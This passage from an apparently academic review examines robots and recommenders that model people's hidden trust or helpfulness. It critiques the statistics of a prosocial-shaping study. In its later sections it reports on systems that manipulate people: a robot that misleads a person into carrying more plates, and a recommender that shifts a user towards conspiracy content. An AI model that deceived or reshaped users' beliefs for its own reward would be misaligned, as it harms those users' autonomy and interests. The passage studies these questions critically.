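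This happens because the regression gives each participant a personal baseline, so the ratio compares people with the same baseline. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* describes the same effect for patients grouped by hospital. Ratios within a group tend to be further from 1 than ratios across the whole population, and the gap widens as outcomes within each group become more similar. In the token game, each group is one person's three decisions, which are very similar. In the first 2024 experiment, the number of times each person helped had a standard deviation of 1.26, whereas independent decisions with the same average would give 0.86. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between any two decisions by one person.

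With a correlation that high, a standard approximation converts 10.42 into an odds ratio of about 3 between the groups. People with an unhelpful robot would then have taken roughly a quarter of their chances to help, and the others half. A doubling is still a large effect, and it fits the two earlier experiments much better than a tenfold increase does.

Signalling multiplied the odds of helping by 1.74, with an interval from 0.94 to 3.22 (p = 0.077), so the regression doesn't establish that it works. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had reported strong evidence that flashing raised helping from 45 to 54 per cent of opportunities. The evidence is weaker if we count each person once instead of each decision, since their averages and standard deviations then give p of about 0.03. Among people who explained why they hadn't helped, the share who said they were unaware of the problem fell from 35 to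 10 per cent with flashing. Flashing may therefore help people notice the robot without making them any more willing to help.

### Four levels of prosociality

Zahedi and colleagues fitted models with two to five hidden states, using 30 random starts for each, and chose the four-state model because it had the highest log-likelihood, −560.23. Over 1,620 responses, this corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 for what each person actually did, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. They named the states non-prosocial, low-prosocial, mid-prosocial and high-prosocial after inspecting the transitions between them.

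The highest likelihood is a poor reason for choosing four states, because adding a state can't lower the best achievable likelihood on the same data. If all 30 five-state runs ended no higher than −560.23, either the fifth state didn't improve the fit or expectation maximisation failed to find the best one. Such a failure would also cast doubt on the four-state result, which relied on the same number of starts.

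The four-state model also has 59 free parameters: three for the starting state, 48 for the transitions after the four robot actions, and eight for the chance of help in each state with and without a signal. These are estimated from three yes-or-no answers per person, with only about 22 people in each combination of robot behaviour and schedule.

A two-state model would have 13 parameters, 46 fewer than the four-state model. If the number of observations in BIC is people times occasions, as in *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024), and we count the occasions with a response, the 46 extra parameters have to raise the log-likelihood by 170 to improve BIC. The two-state model would therefore have the better BIC if its log-likelihood were above about −730, or about −705 if we count only the 540 people. Zahedi and colleagues don't report this log-likelihood, so readers can't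 tell which model has the better BIC. Even if the four-state model does, that would be weak evidence of four levels of prosociality, because *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* found that AIC and BIC tend to choose too many states for complex real data, as extra states absorb whatever the model leaves out.

This model leaves out fixed differences between people, although the strong correlation between each person's decisions suggests that they matter. With only three responses from each person, someone who was always going to help is hard to distinguish from someone who became helpful because of the robot's first rescue.

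No participant in the data met a robot that helped in some rounds and refused in others, or one that signalled only sometimes. A policy that adapts to the person behaves this way, so the model's predictions of its effects are extrapolations.

### What the robot gains from a prosocial person

The robot's reward has no term for the tokens it collects. It consists of the value of the person's current state, minus 15 points for each rescue and 15 for each signal. The value of a state is

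R(s) = exp(r · xₛ) − C

where xₛ is a score based on the total number of tokens collected when people were in that state: 45, 48, 56 and 67, from the lowest state to the highest. C is set so that the lowest state is worth zero. The designer chooses r, which controls how steeply the value rises. The table gives the values that follow from the formula for the settings that Zahedi and colleagues tried.

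| r | Non-prosocial | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 2.9 | 13.9 | 40.8 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 9.9 | 51.6 | 176 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 17.8 | 97.1 | 358 |

The gap between the lowest and highest states is always 22 tokens, but depending on r it can be worth almost nothing or more than 20 rescues. The token counts come from data, while r and the shape of the curve are choices. At r = 0.06, moving someone from mid to high gains 26.9 points for every round they stay there, while moving them from non-prosocial to low gains only 2.9. If both moves were equally easy, the robot would focus on people who were already fairly helpful.

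The cost of 15 for a rescue reflects how long, on average, helping interrupted the robot. Zahedi and colleagues gave signalling the same cost because they judged the interruption to be comparable. This is harder to justify, since a robot locked in a room can do little that signalling would interrupt.

To see how much these choices matter, they solved the model for each of the five values of r with costs of 0, 5, 15 and 30, and recorded what the robot did in two consecutive rounds. The person was stuck in the first round and the robot in the second. The robot mostly chose to help only when r was 0.08 or more. With a smaller r or a high cost, it usually left the person stuck. After a rescue, it was more likely to signal when r was at least 0.06 and the cost of signalling was low or moderate. At larger values of r, it signalled even when the cost was high.

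The experiment with people used r = 0.06, which is below the level at which helping dominated in this analysis. The robot could still have helped in the experiment, because its belief could change over nine rounds as it saw how the person behaved. The low value of r makes the number of rescues an important result.

### The test against four other robots

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 100 new people, 20 for each of five policies. The robot was stuck in rounds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the person in the four rounds between, so each person had five chances to help. The learned policy, which the researchers computed with SARSOP, faced these competitors:

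- A robot that always helped and always signalled.
- A robot that never did either.
- A reactive robot, which helped if the person had helped at the last opportunity, and signalled if they had not.
- A myopic robot, which used the same fitted model and reward but looked only one step ahead.

The table gives each competitor's result minus the learned policy's result. Team score is the number of tokens the person and the robot collected per round.

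| Policy | Team score | p | Rate of human help | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help and signal | +0.03 | 1.0 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Reactive | −5.19 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Myopic | −6.13 | 0.001 | −0.18 | 0.0003 |
| Never help or signal | −12.96 | below 0.001 | −0.17 | 0.0006 |

The learned policy had a clearly better team score than the reactive, myopic and passive robots. The robot that always helped scored 0.03 tokens higher than the learned policy, a negligible difference. Zahedi and colleagues nevertheless write that their policy did better than all the baselines on every measure. On human help, the learned policy did significantly better than only the myopic and passive robots.

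Team score is also a poor measure of whether people became more helpful. A person who gets stuck after 20 seconds and isn't rescued loses up to 70 seconds of collecting. A rescue gives back most of that time, whether or not it makes the person more willing to help. A robot that never helps would therefore have a worse team score even if every participant were equally willing to help. The same applies to any policy that rescues people less often, which may be why teams with the reactive robot scored fewer tokens but showed no detectable drop in human help.

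Always helping is thus an obvious strategy for this game, and it needs no belief, fitted model or value for r. Zahedi and colleagues argue that their policy matched it with "fewer costly actions". The always-helping robot takes a costly action in each of the nine rounds (four rescues and five signals), costing 135 points in total. They report no corresponding count for the learned policy, so the published results don't support the claim, though it may be true. They also expect the two policies to behave similarly when the value of prosocial states outweighs the costs.

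The reward also gives too much weight to taking fewer actions. When a robot stops to rescue someone, it collects fewer tokens, and the team score already includes that loss. Getting the same score with fewer rescues would be a real benefit only if rescues had some other drawback, such as battery use or wear, and in the game they have none.

### Did people become more helpful during the test?

People helped at different rates under different policies, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If people were about as consistent from one decision to the next as in 2024, the difference between two groups of 20 would have a standard error of roughly 0.1. A gap of 0.18 would then be less than two standard errors, and wouldn't be significant after correction for comparing five policies. But the reported p-value of 0.0003 implies a standard error of about 0.04. The overall test of differences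 between policies gave only p = 0.026, though it used just the first and last rounds. Zahedi and colleagues don't state what they counted as one observation in the pairwise tests. If they counted each round separately, the p-values are too small.

The comparison with the always-helping robot is just as imprecise. Human help was 0.08 higher with the learned policy. That difference could easily be chance, but groups of 20 people are too small to rule out a useful advantage.

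If shaping works, the differences between the policies should grow over the rounds. In the first round, no rescue has yet happened, so the robots can differ only in whether they signal. By the ninth, a robot that has made people more willing to help should be getting more help than one that hasn't. Zahedi and colleagues tested for this growing difference and found no significant effect on human help (p = 0.18) or team score (p = 0.35). The experiment was small and could have missed a real effect, but this was the most direct test of shaping they reported.

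They did find a divergence in cumulative tokens (p = 0.001), which they take as evidence that behaviour evolved differently under different policies. But running totals can diverge even when behaviour doesn't change, because a constant gap of 13 tokens per round adds up to 117 after nine rounds.

Helping also rose significantly between the first and last rounds across all the policies taken together. We would expect this rise even without any rescues, because people in the 2025 experiment helped more as they became familiar with the game.

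### The robot's belief is not a measurement

As further evidence of faster shaping, Zahedi and colleagues report that the robot's belief moved towards the higher prosocial states more quickly under the learned policy than when the robot always helped and signalled. But in rounds when the person is stuck, only the fitted transition model changes that belief, so it can move towards those states after a rescue even if the person hasn't changed.

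The design of the comparison also favours the learned policy. The planner chooses actions that the model predicts will lead to high-value states, after subtracting a penalty for the actions themselves, so the model's estimate of those states is close to the quantity the planner is designed to increase. The independent evidence is what people did when the robot was stuck, and on that measure the learned policy did not differ significantly from always helping.

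The paper defines its central term, prosocial shaping, as choosing actions that shape "the robot's belief about the human's latent prosocial state". By that definition, a robot succeeds when its own estimate goes up. People who work with such a robot care about whether the person has changed, which the definition makes easy to overlook.

Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They neither observed nor controlled people's true intentions, and they describe their conclusions as based on "inferred behavioral patterns rather than verified internal motivations". The earlier questionnaires show that people could have many motives for the same response. People in 2024 said they had freed the robot to return a favour, because they thought the game was cooperative, because they felt sorry for it, or because they might need its help later. Those who left it stuck included people who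 were competing with it and people who didn't know how to open the door. A single scale from non-prosocial to high-prosocial puts the confused participant and the competitive one in the same place, although explaining how the doors work would change only the confused participant's behaviour.

The model's hidden state is also supposed to cover willingness to help other people, but the nine-round test measured only how much people helped the robot. A final round with a new partner, as in the 2025 experiment, would have shown whether people had become more helpful in general or had only learned to cooperate with one robot.

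## How well do these models predict real people?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a robot did better with a model of the person than without one. This is one of four tests for such a model, and a model can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What passing shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction: the model predicts new people's responses better than one without hidden states | Earlier behaviour contains information that the simpler model misses | Whether the hidden state is trust, and whether the robot's actions change it |
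| Agreement: the model's beliefs match an independent measure, such as a questionnaire | The name of the hidden state is reasonable | Whether the model predicts what people do |
| Transfer: the model predicts behaviour under a robot policy absent from the training data | The estimated effects of the robot's actions hold outside the log | Whether they hold for other policies too |
| Planning: the robot gets better results by planning with the model | The policy is useful | Whether the model is accurate, and whether a simple rule would do as well |

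How much a held-out comparison shows depends on the baseline. In the toy model, a hidden state easily beats a constant guess at how often people help, but so does a rule that uses only the person's last response. With two responses per person, that rule can match the hidden-state model exactly. The last-response rule is the fairer baseline because the hidden state helps only when earlier responses add information to the latest one. It is also useful to compare the model with a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the whole history. If the network predicts much better, the hidden states have left out something important about the past.

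Agreement with a questionnaire is informative because ratings and behaviour can diverge. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) had 21 people supervise a simulated drone as it followed roads and coastlines. Each person supervised the same five flights twice. They took control about as often the second time (p = 0.14), but their trust ratings differed clearly (p < 0.01). A model that inferred trust from the interventions alone would have missed that change. Ratings can also be wrong, as several participants said they had pressed the buttons for "trust gained" or "trust lost" by accident.

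### Good results from a wrong model

In the rescue example, a model that predicts people less accurately can lead to a better decision. With two requests to come and a belief of 0.5, the robot should assist. The true chance that a rescue wins over an unwilling person is 0.30, so the person helps at a later request with probability 0.64. A badly fitted model that puts the chance of winning the person over at 0.90 predicts 0.85 instead of 0.64, but the robot still correctly assists. A second model puts the chance at 0.25 and predicts 0.62, which is almost correct. With this model the robot leaves the person stuck, because the expected gain of 0.98 points is less than the 1 point that a rescue loses. This mistake loses only 0.12 points.

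Something similar may have happened in the assistance-seeking experiment. The trust-aware robot's median score was 15 points above the baseline's, but the fitted model predicted a gain of at most about 3 points. The policy did well in the planning test even though the model did badly in the transfer test.

An accurate model of the person can also fail to improve results. In the token game, a robot that always helped scored as well as the learned policy. If no policy does much better than always helping, even a perfect model could improve the score only slightly.

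### Realistic models and useful models

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) at Monash University measured how far a model's realism and usefulness can diverge. They built eight models of drivers from recordings of German motorways, and six models of a person handing over an object from recordings of pairs of people. The models ranged from simple equations to neural networks, and two of the driver models accelerated and steered at random.

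Against each model, they trained a robot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation. They repeated the training three times and then tested every robot with every type of model, refitted to separate recordings. They also scored the models with standard measures of realism, which compare simulated movements with real ones. For each measure, they calculated

regret = (best reward − reward with the model the measure prefers) ÷ (best reward − worst reward)

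where each reward is a robot's average over all the test models. A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the most useful model for training, and 1 means that it picked the least useful.

| Measure of realism | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average mismatch in hand-picked features, such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, using principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
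| Fréchet distance, using features learned by a neural network | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |

The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of two sets of movements. The ranges come from different settings of the method that summarises the movements, so the choice of setting could determine whether selecting by the measure gave a good model or a bad one. Selecting by the measure in the first row gave the best model for driving but the worst for handover.

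A neural network had the closest match on hand-picked features of any driver model. It gave the best or nearly the best training, although its simulated cars had a crash rate of 63 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent or less for the three models based on traffic equations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult drivers prepare a robot for easier ones, as long as the difficult drivers' behaviour isn't completely random.

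That explanation is plausible, but the scoring also favours robots trained with reckless drivers, because the average reward gives every test model equal weight and five of the eight driver types crash at least 44 per cent of the time. A test using only the Intelligent Driver Model, one of the traffic equations, avoids this problem. In that test, robots trained on five other models all earned more than the robot trained on the Intelligent Driver Model.

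No people took part in these tests, and none of the models has a hidden state such as trust, so the study is not direct evidence about belief-space planning. Its results are still a warning that a designer who chooses between models of trust by fit alone may choose the less useful one.

### One model for everyone

Most of the models in the earlier sections use one set of probabilities for all participants. Xu and Gregory Dudek instead fitted a separate model to each person. In their Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), trust is a number from 0 to 1 that changes every few seconds:

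expected trust = previous trust + bias + w₁ · performance + w₂ · change in performance

The person's interventions and occasional reports then correct the estimate of trust. The bias, the weights and the parameters that link trust to interventions are specific to each person. Xu fitted them with a variant of expectation maximisation that fills in a single value of trust at each step, rather than weighting all possible values by their probability as Baum-Welch does.

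Xu trained each model on a person's first five flights and tested it on the next five. For one participant described in detail, the root-mean-square error for trust ratings was 0.09, calculated from only five ratings. The model also correctly predicted 72 per cent of the person's decisions to intervene or not, and 70 per cent of their reports that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The 72 per cent is hard to judge alone, because always predicting "no intervention" would do equally well for someone who intervened 28 per cent of the time.

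In the fitted model, every three seconds of good flying raised this person's trust by 0.0064, and every three seconds of continued failure lowered it by 0.0089, about 1.4 times as much. Someone else's values could be quite different. In Xu's regression, ratings depended strongly on who gave them, as well as on how often that person had intervened.

Personal models need personal data, which a robot doesn't have when it first meets someone. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start from the values that fitted other people and adjust them as the new person reports their trust. Their model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

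predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A success adds wˢ to α, and a failure adds wᶠ to β. (One sentence in the paper swaps these, but the equations use this version.) Each person has their own two weights and two starting totals.

The data came from 39 people who rated their trust after each of 100 trials with drones that warned of possible threats. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. They compared their model with OPTIMo and with ARMAV, an older model in which trust depends linearly on its previous value and on recent performance.

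| Model | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 0.072 |
| ARMAV | 0.101 |
| OPTIMo, using only the robot's performance | 0.139 |

Xu had found OPTIMo more accurate than earlier models. The ranking probably changed because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's performance, without the interventions that OPTIMo uses to correct its estimates. Their result supports their own model for robots that can't observe interventions, but doesn't show which model is better for robots that can.

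The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that repeats the person's last rating. Most people's trust settled as the trials went on, so this might have worked well. More frequent ratings did reduce the error, which was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" kept changing theirs, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. One of the two features they sorted by was the model's prediction error, so people were labelled "oscillators" partly because the model predicted them badly. The four disbelievers are easier to recognise because they almost always gave very low ratings. A pooled transition model would wrongly predict that a run of successes would raise their trust.

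Personal differences matter for helpfulness too. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, studied 140 people in an online office game. Participants did timed maintenance jobs while a delivery robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The fitted model is

log-odds of helping = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ

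where h is the person's own helpfulness, which is hidden and never changes. Busyness, b, is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next job, divided by the time they have. The last variable, ρ, is how often the robot asked in its last five encounters with the person.

People led the robot to the right room after 29 per cent of 1,260 requests. They helped less when they were busy. Frequent requests put them off when they were busy but made no significant difference in their free time. Some people helped only when they had nothing else to do, while others risked being late. Helping between people seems to depend on similar factors, since *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* predicted people's choices from the costs, the benefits and a personal bias towards helping.

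Nanavati and colleagues then had robots plan with this model and with versions that left out either the personal or the contextual part. With the full model, the robot did about 1.5 times as well and received more help while asking less often. This tests planning better than most experiments in the earlier sections, because comparing the versions shows what each part of the model contributes. However, the model treats h as fixed. If a rescue really makes someone more helpful, as the token game suggests, the robot would conclude that they had always been helpful.

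### Does the past matter once we know the present?

In a Markov model, a person's history has no further effect once we know their present state. This is hard to test on pooled data, because differences between people can look like memory. Suppose half of all people always help with probability 0.9 and the other half always help with probability 0.2. Among people who have just refused, those who helped the time before will help next with probability 0.45, and those who refused both times with probability 0.21. The older response is informative only because it is evidence of which kind of person gave it. A model with one set of probabilities and no lasting types could explain this pattern only with a long memory, which these people don't have.

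Evidence also suggests that the timing of successes and failures affects trust. Chen and colleagues found that early successes raised trust more than later ones in their table-clearing data. Guo and Yang argue that a first failure can damage trust much more than the same failure after long experience, and several of Xu's participants said that their trust had fluctuated a lot at the start. A two-state model can't represent these effects, because in such a model a failure has the same chance of turning high trust into low trust on the first trial as on the hundredth.

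With Guo and Yang's running totals, a failure can lower trust less after a run of successes than it would at the start. Suppose a person starts with α = 100 and β = 50, each success adds 20 to α, and each failure adds 50 to β. A failure on the first trial lowers trust, α/(α + β), from 0.67 to 0.50. After 20 successes, the same failure lowers it only from 0.91 to 0.83.

The order of events has no lasting effect in this model. One failure and 20 successes leave trust at 0.83 whether the failure came first or last. The model therefore doesn't fit people who never forgive a bad first impression or people who care mainly about recent events.

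A designer can restore the Markov assumption by adding the relevant history to the state. Guo and Yang's model is Markov if the state includes both totals, but not if it includes only trust. A robot usually knows how often it has failed, so a mixed-observability model can include that count in its visible part. The planner must then consider more situations, but its belief is no harder to represent. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* uses a similar idea without hidden states. Its decision tree explained 65 per cent of the variation in held-out trust ratings, and the researchers then replaced some inputs with running totals so that the model would take past outcomes into account.

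These models also assume how long a step lasts. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) object that models like Guo and Yang's update their estimates of trust only when a task ends. Their model updates its estimate continually while a robot arm moves tiles. But the people training it rated their trust only after each task, so those ratings can't show whether the estimates made during a task are right.

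### Is one number enough?

A person may step in because they distrust the robot or simply because they are watching it. To separate these causes, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* estimates how engaged the supervisor is with a second task, keeping a cursor on a moving ball, from how well they do it. It models trust and engagement as two numbers that change linearly, fitted by expectation maximisation to data from eleven people.

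For a hard object, the fitted probability that the person lets the robot continue is

S(0.20 · trust + 0.40 · engagement − 2.7)

where S again turns a number into a probability. If trust is 7 and engagement is 9, both out of 10, the probability is 0.91. It falls to 0.82 if trust drops by four points, and to 0.67 if engagement drops by four points instead. A model with trust as its only hidden state would interpret many interruptions by attentive supervisors as distrust. Supervisors also interrupted 17.3 per cent of the time in the researchers' earlier study without a second task, compared with 9.5 per cent here. Probabilities fitted to supervisors with one job would therefore be wrong for supervisors with two.

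The trust equation needs careful reading:

new trust = 0.92 · old trust + effect of the event + noise

Asking for help with a hard object adds 0.52 to trust, and the paper concludes that asking can increase trust. But trust also loses 8 per cent of its value at every step, so asking raises trust only if it starts below about 6.5. At 7, close to the average rating in the study, asking leaves trust almost unchanged. For an easy object, asking adds 0.26 and raises trust only if it starts below about 3.3.

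Five new people then worked with a robot that planned with this model and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with 16 interruptions for the first robot, and 57 with 23 interruptions for the second. These results are encouraging, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion. Neither this experiment nor the other assistance-seeking one tested a robot that always asks for help with hard objects.

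The messages that a robot sends after a failure also strain the idea of a single scale. In the hospital delivery study, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated these probabilities:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
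| Failure, then a denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Person steers the robot instead | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Denial is the best message for keeping high trust and has no effect on low trust. A long explanation is the only message with much chance of repairing trust. The evidence for this ranking is weak. The robot failed in a quarter of the deliveries it made, so even if people had sent it in all 960 trials, each message would have followed only about 60 failures. Expectation maximisation then divided those failures between high and low trust, so the estimates of 0.10 and 0.04 may rest on only a few recoveries.

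A denial may also affect both how capable and how honest people think a robot is. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would delegate control to a simulated drone, and found that trust was strongly related to people's beliefs about both its abilities and its intentions. Someone who believes a denial may keep their faith in the robot's ability. If they later learn that the denial was false, they may doubt the robot's honesty but still think it delivers well, and a single number for trust can't represent that combination.

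The hidden state in this study may reflect more than trust. Participants gained 50 points for a successful robot delivery, lost 100 for a failed one, and gained 30 for steering the robot themselves. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it was worth 12.5 points on average. Steering was the better choice for anyone who believed the robot succeeded less than about 87 per cent of the time. People in the "high trust" state sent it almost every time, perhaps because they overestimated its success rate or because steering was tedious. The model's beliefs rose with people's own trust ratings, which supports calling the state trust. But that comparison used medians of three-trial averages, which hide individual mismatches.

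Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so participants were in effect rating a series of different robots. The model assumes that trust lost in one robot carries over fully to the next.

### People who learn the robot's rule

A transition model describes how people react to the robot's actions, but people can also react to the reasons for those actions. For example, a person who notices that the robot assists people who refuse to help has a good reason to refuse. In the toy problem with two requests remaining, the robot assists only if its belief in high willingness is below about 0.71. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5, the robot assists, and the person then has a chance to help. Helping raises the belief to 0.88, so the robot won't assist them the next time they get stuck, whereas refusing lowers it to 0.17, so the robot will.

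The planner can't predict that reaction. The robots in the token game's training data either always helped or never did, so no participant could learn that refusing brings more rescues. People do notice such patterns, as the table-carrying and merging experiments showed.

One remedy is to model what the person believes about the robot, as Mun and colleagues did with the driver's changing impression of the car. Another is to collect data under the new policy and refit the model. Either way, a transfer test has to run long enough for people to work out what the robot is doing.

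### Short sessions and few relationships

The available data come mostly from brief encounters. Participants in the token game's training data each played for seven and a half minutes. Nanavati and colleagues' study of online workers took 35 minutes, and the delivery study took about an hour. Guo and Yang had participants complete 100 trials in about an hour, which they list as a limitation.

The practice period can affect the results of such short sessions. In the delivery model, an estimated 94 per cent of people began with low trust, which Mangalindan and colleagues attribute partly to failures during the five practice trials. Paid volunteers also have less at stake than hospital staff whose patients are waiting for medicine, and researchers usually remove the least attentive participants. The remaining participants may watch the robot more closely than a busy worker would.

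Studies with physically present, autonomous robots are also uncommon. Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely examine how trust forms when no hidden operator controls the robot, and they ran an in-person pilot study to do so. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* calls collecting such data tedious and contrasts it with the text that language models get from the internet.

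The study of AI recommendations was unusually long, with 53 people taking part over several weeks, but they were searching images, not working beside a robot. A log from a single session leaves out ordinary events such as nights, weekends and conversations with colleagues, so a model fitted to it can't estimate whether trust lost in a household or factory robot on Friday will have returned by Monday.

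## When is it acceptable for a robot to shape a person's state?

A planner can influence people without being instructed to. If the robot's actions change the person's state in the transition model, and that state affects later rewards, the planner will change the person whenever doing so increases its expected reward. For example, the toy robot's reward counts only its own points, but it rescues people because a rescue makes them more likely to help it later.

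In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for a simple case. The person has two possible sets of wishes, and the system can switch them from the first to the second but not back. The reward at each step reflects the person's wishes at that step. If the average reward after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the planning horizon is long enough.

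A short planning horizon rules out influence whose rewards come slowly, but still allows influence that is rewarded immediately. In another example, a recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait because it attracts attention immediately, while one that plans further ahead avoids clickbait because users become disillusioned.

### Exploiting what people assume

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a person who doesn't know the robot's aims and has to infer them from its actions. The paper calls a person "trusting" if they assume that the robot acts as though its aims were already known, and so never acts to influence anyone. The robot's model of the person includes this assumption, so the person's belief about the robot becomes part of the state, and the robot can plan how to change it.

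In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry in the same turn. Each gains a point for every plate on the table at the end and loses c × (number of plates)² for each turn's carrying, where c is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. A robot that isn't trying to influence the person brings two plates each turn. It would bring only one if its c were between 1/3 and 1, because carrying a second plate would then lose more points than it gained. A trusting person who sees the robot bring one plate therefore concludes that carrying is hard for it, and fetches two plates on the next turn.

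| Robot's behaviour | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if its aims were known | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Exploits the person's assumption | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by misleading the person, who loses 2, and the table ends up a plate short.

Being suspicious of the robot only partly protects a person. A fully rational person realises that a robot with c as low as 1/7 would also bring one plate to influence them. But if they initially thought that any c from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, they still end up carrying two plates. They avoid this only if they were already confident that carrying is easy for the robot.

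The tactic doesn't always harm the person. In a simulation where a robot and a person push a table towards a goal, the robot first pulled the table away from the goal so that the person would take over, and both did better on their own objectives as a result. The simulated person greatly underestimated at the start how strongly the robot's objective penalised effort, so the pull at first moved the person's estimate towards the truth.

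Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a keyboard. One robot always helped to balance it. The other unbalanced it at the start to make the person take over. Losey and Sadigh wrote this behaviour by hand, so the experiment tests how people respond to the tactic, not whether a planner would discover it. People did more of the work with the second robot, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that keeping the pendulum upright wasn't this robot's goal, rating that goal at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05 and 5.45, p = 0.38). People misled in this way may therefore see no reason to complain.

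Losey and Sadigh propose no protection against such exploitation. They present the tactic as useful, for instance in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave the patient passive. This is fair if the patient has agreed to it. Someone setting a table hasn't agreed to be tricked into carrying plates, although they might not mind afterwards.

### Whose wishes count?

Whether a person minds having their state shaped can depend on what the robot did. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a changeable state θ, which includes the person's wishes and beliefs and determines how they rate each outcome. A designer then has to choose which value of θ to use when rating outcomes.

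| Standard | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Earlier wishes | Total reward as rated by the starting state θ₀ |
| Later wishes | Total reward as rated by the final state |
| Wishes at the time | Each step's reward as rated by the state at that step |
| Wishes without the system | Each step's reward as rated by the states the person would have had if the system had done nothing |

A system that serves a person's earlier wishes gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can keep pushing them towards something they no longer want. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this initial ambition talks him into poetry. He comes to dislike it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his new wishes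 don't count.

Judging a system by people's later wishes makes sense when they learn from experience, but it also rewards the system for changing what they want. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would become a believer and want more if the system showed him some. If the system is judged by his final wishes, converting him is the best policy even when the interaction lasts only one step. If each step is judged by his wishes at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one +100, so converting him is still the best policy when the interaction lasts at least three steps.

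If the assistant is judged against what would have happened without it, converting Bob doesn't count in its favour. This standard fails for Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. It also can't account for cases where a tutor or therapist improves someone's judgement beyond what they would have reached alone.

Carroll and colleagues also try two stricter rules. One forbids the system from changing how the person's wishes would have developed without it, which leaves only inaction in most of their examples. The other allows influence if every version of the person the system could produce rates the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rule also leaves only inaction. They conclude that there may be no definitive standard and designers will have to choose between excessive caution and contestable judgements about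 which influence is legitimate.

The difficulty is more serious for some hidden states than for others. We can check trust against how often the robot succeeds, and most people would welcome a lower workload both before and after the change. Willingness to help is harder, because whether you give up your own tokens to free a robot depends partly on what you value. The reward Zahedi and colleagues used for prosocial states has no term for whether people are glad to have become more helpful.

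A designer who has chosen a standard can build it into the objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for a system that recommends items x to a user with hidden preferences u. The user's engagement is the product u·x, and the system maximises the expected total of

uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ uₜⁿ·xₜ

where uₜ is the user's current preferences, u₀ their initial ones, and uₜⁿ the "natural" ones they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. An item scores well only if the user would also have liked it before, and without the system's influence. The table shows results for simulated users, with equal weights.

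| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The added terms kept preferences much closer to both baselines but reduced current engagement by about 30 per cent. These figures come from training and scoring with the true simulated users, which no designer has. When the researchers trained and scored with a model learned from logs instead, the two policies were still ranked correctly. But the learned model greatly overestimated the engagement-only policy, the one that most needed checking, with a total of 7.17 across the three rows against a true total of 3.36. Its estimate for the other policy was close (15.15 against 15.52).

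### The case for shaping

In the rescue game, the robot has no neutral action, because leaving someone stuck can change their willingness too. The meaning of "without the robot" is also unclear here, since only the other player can free someone who is stuck.

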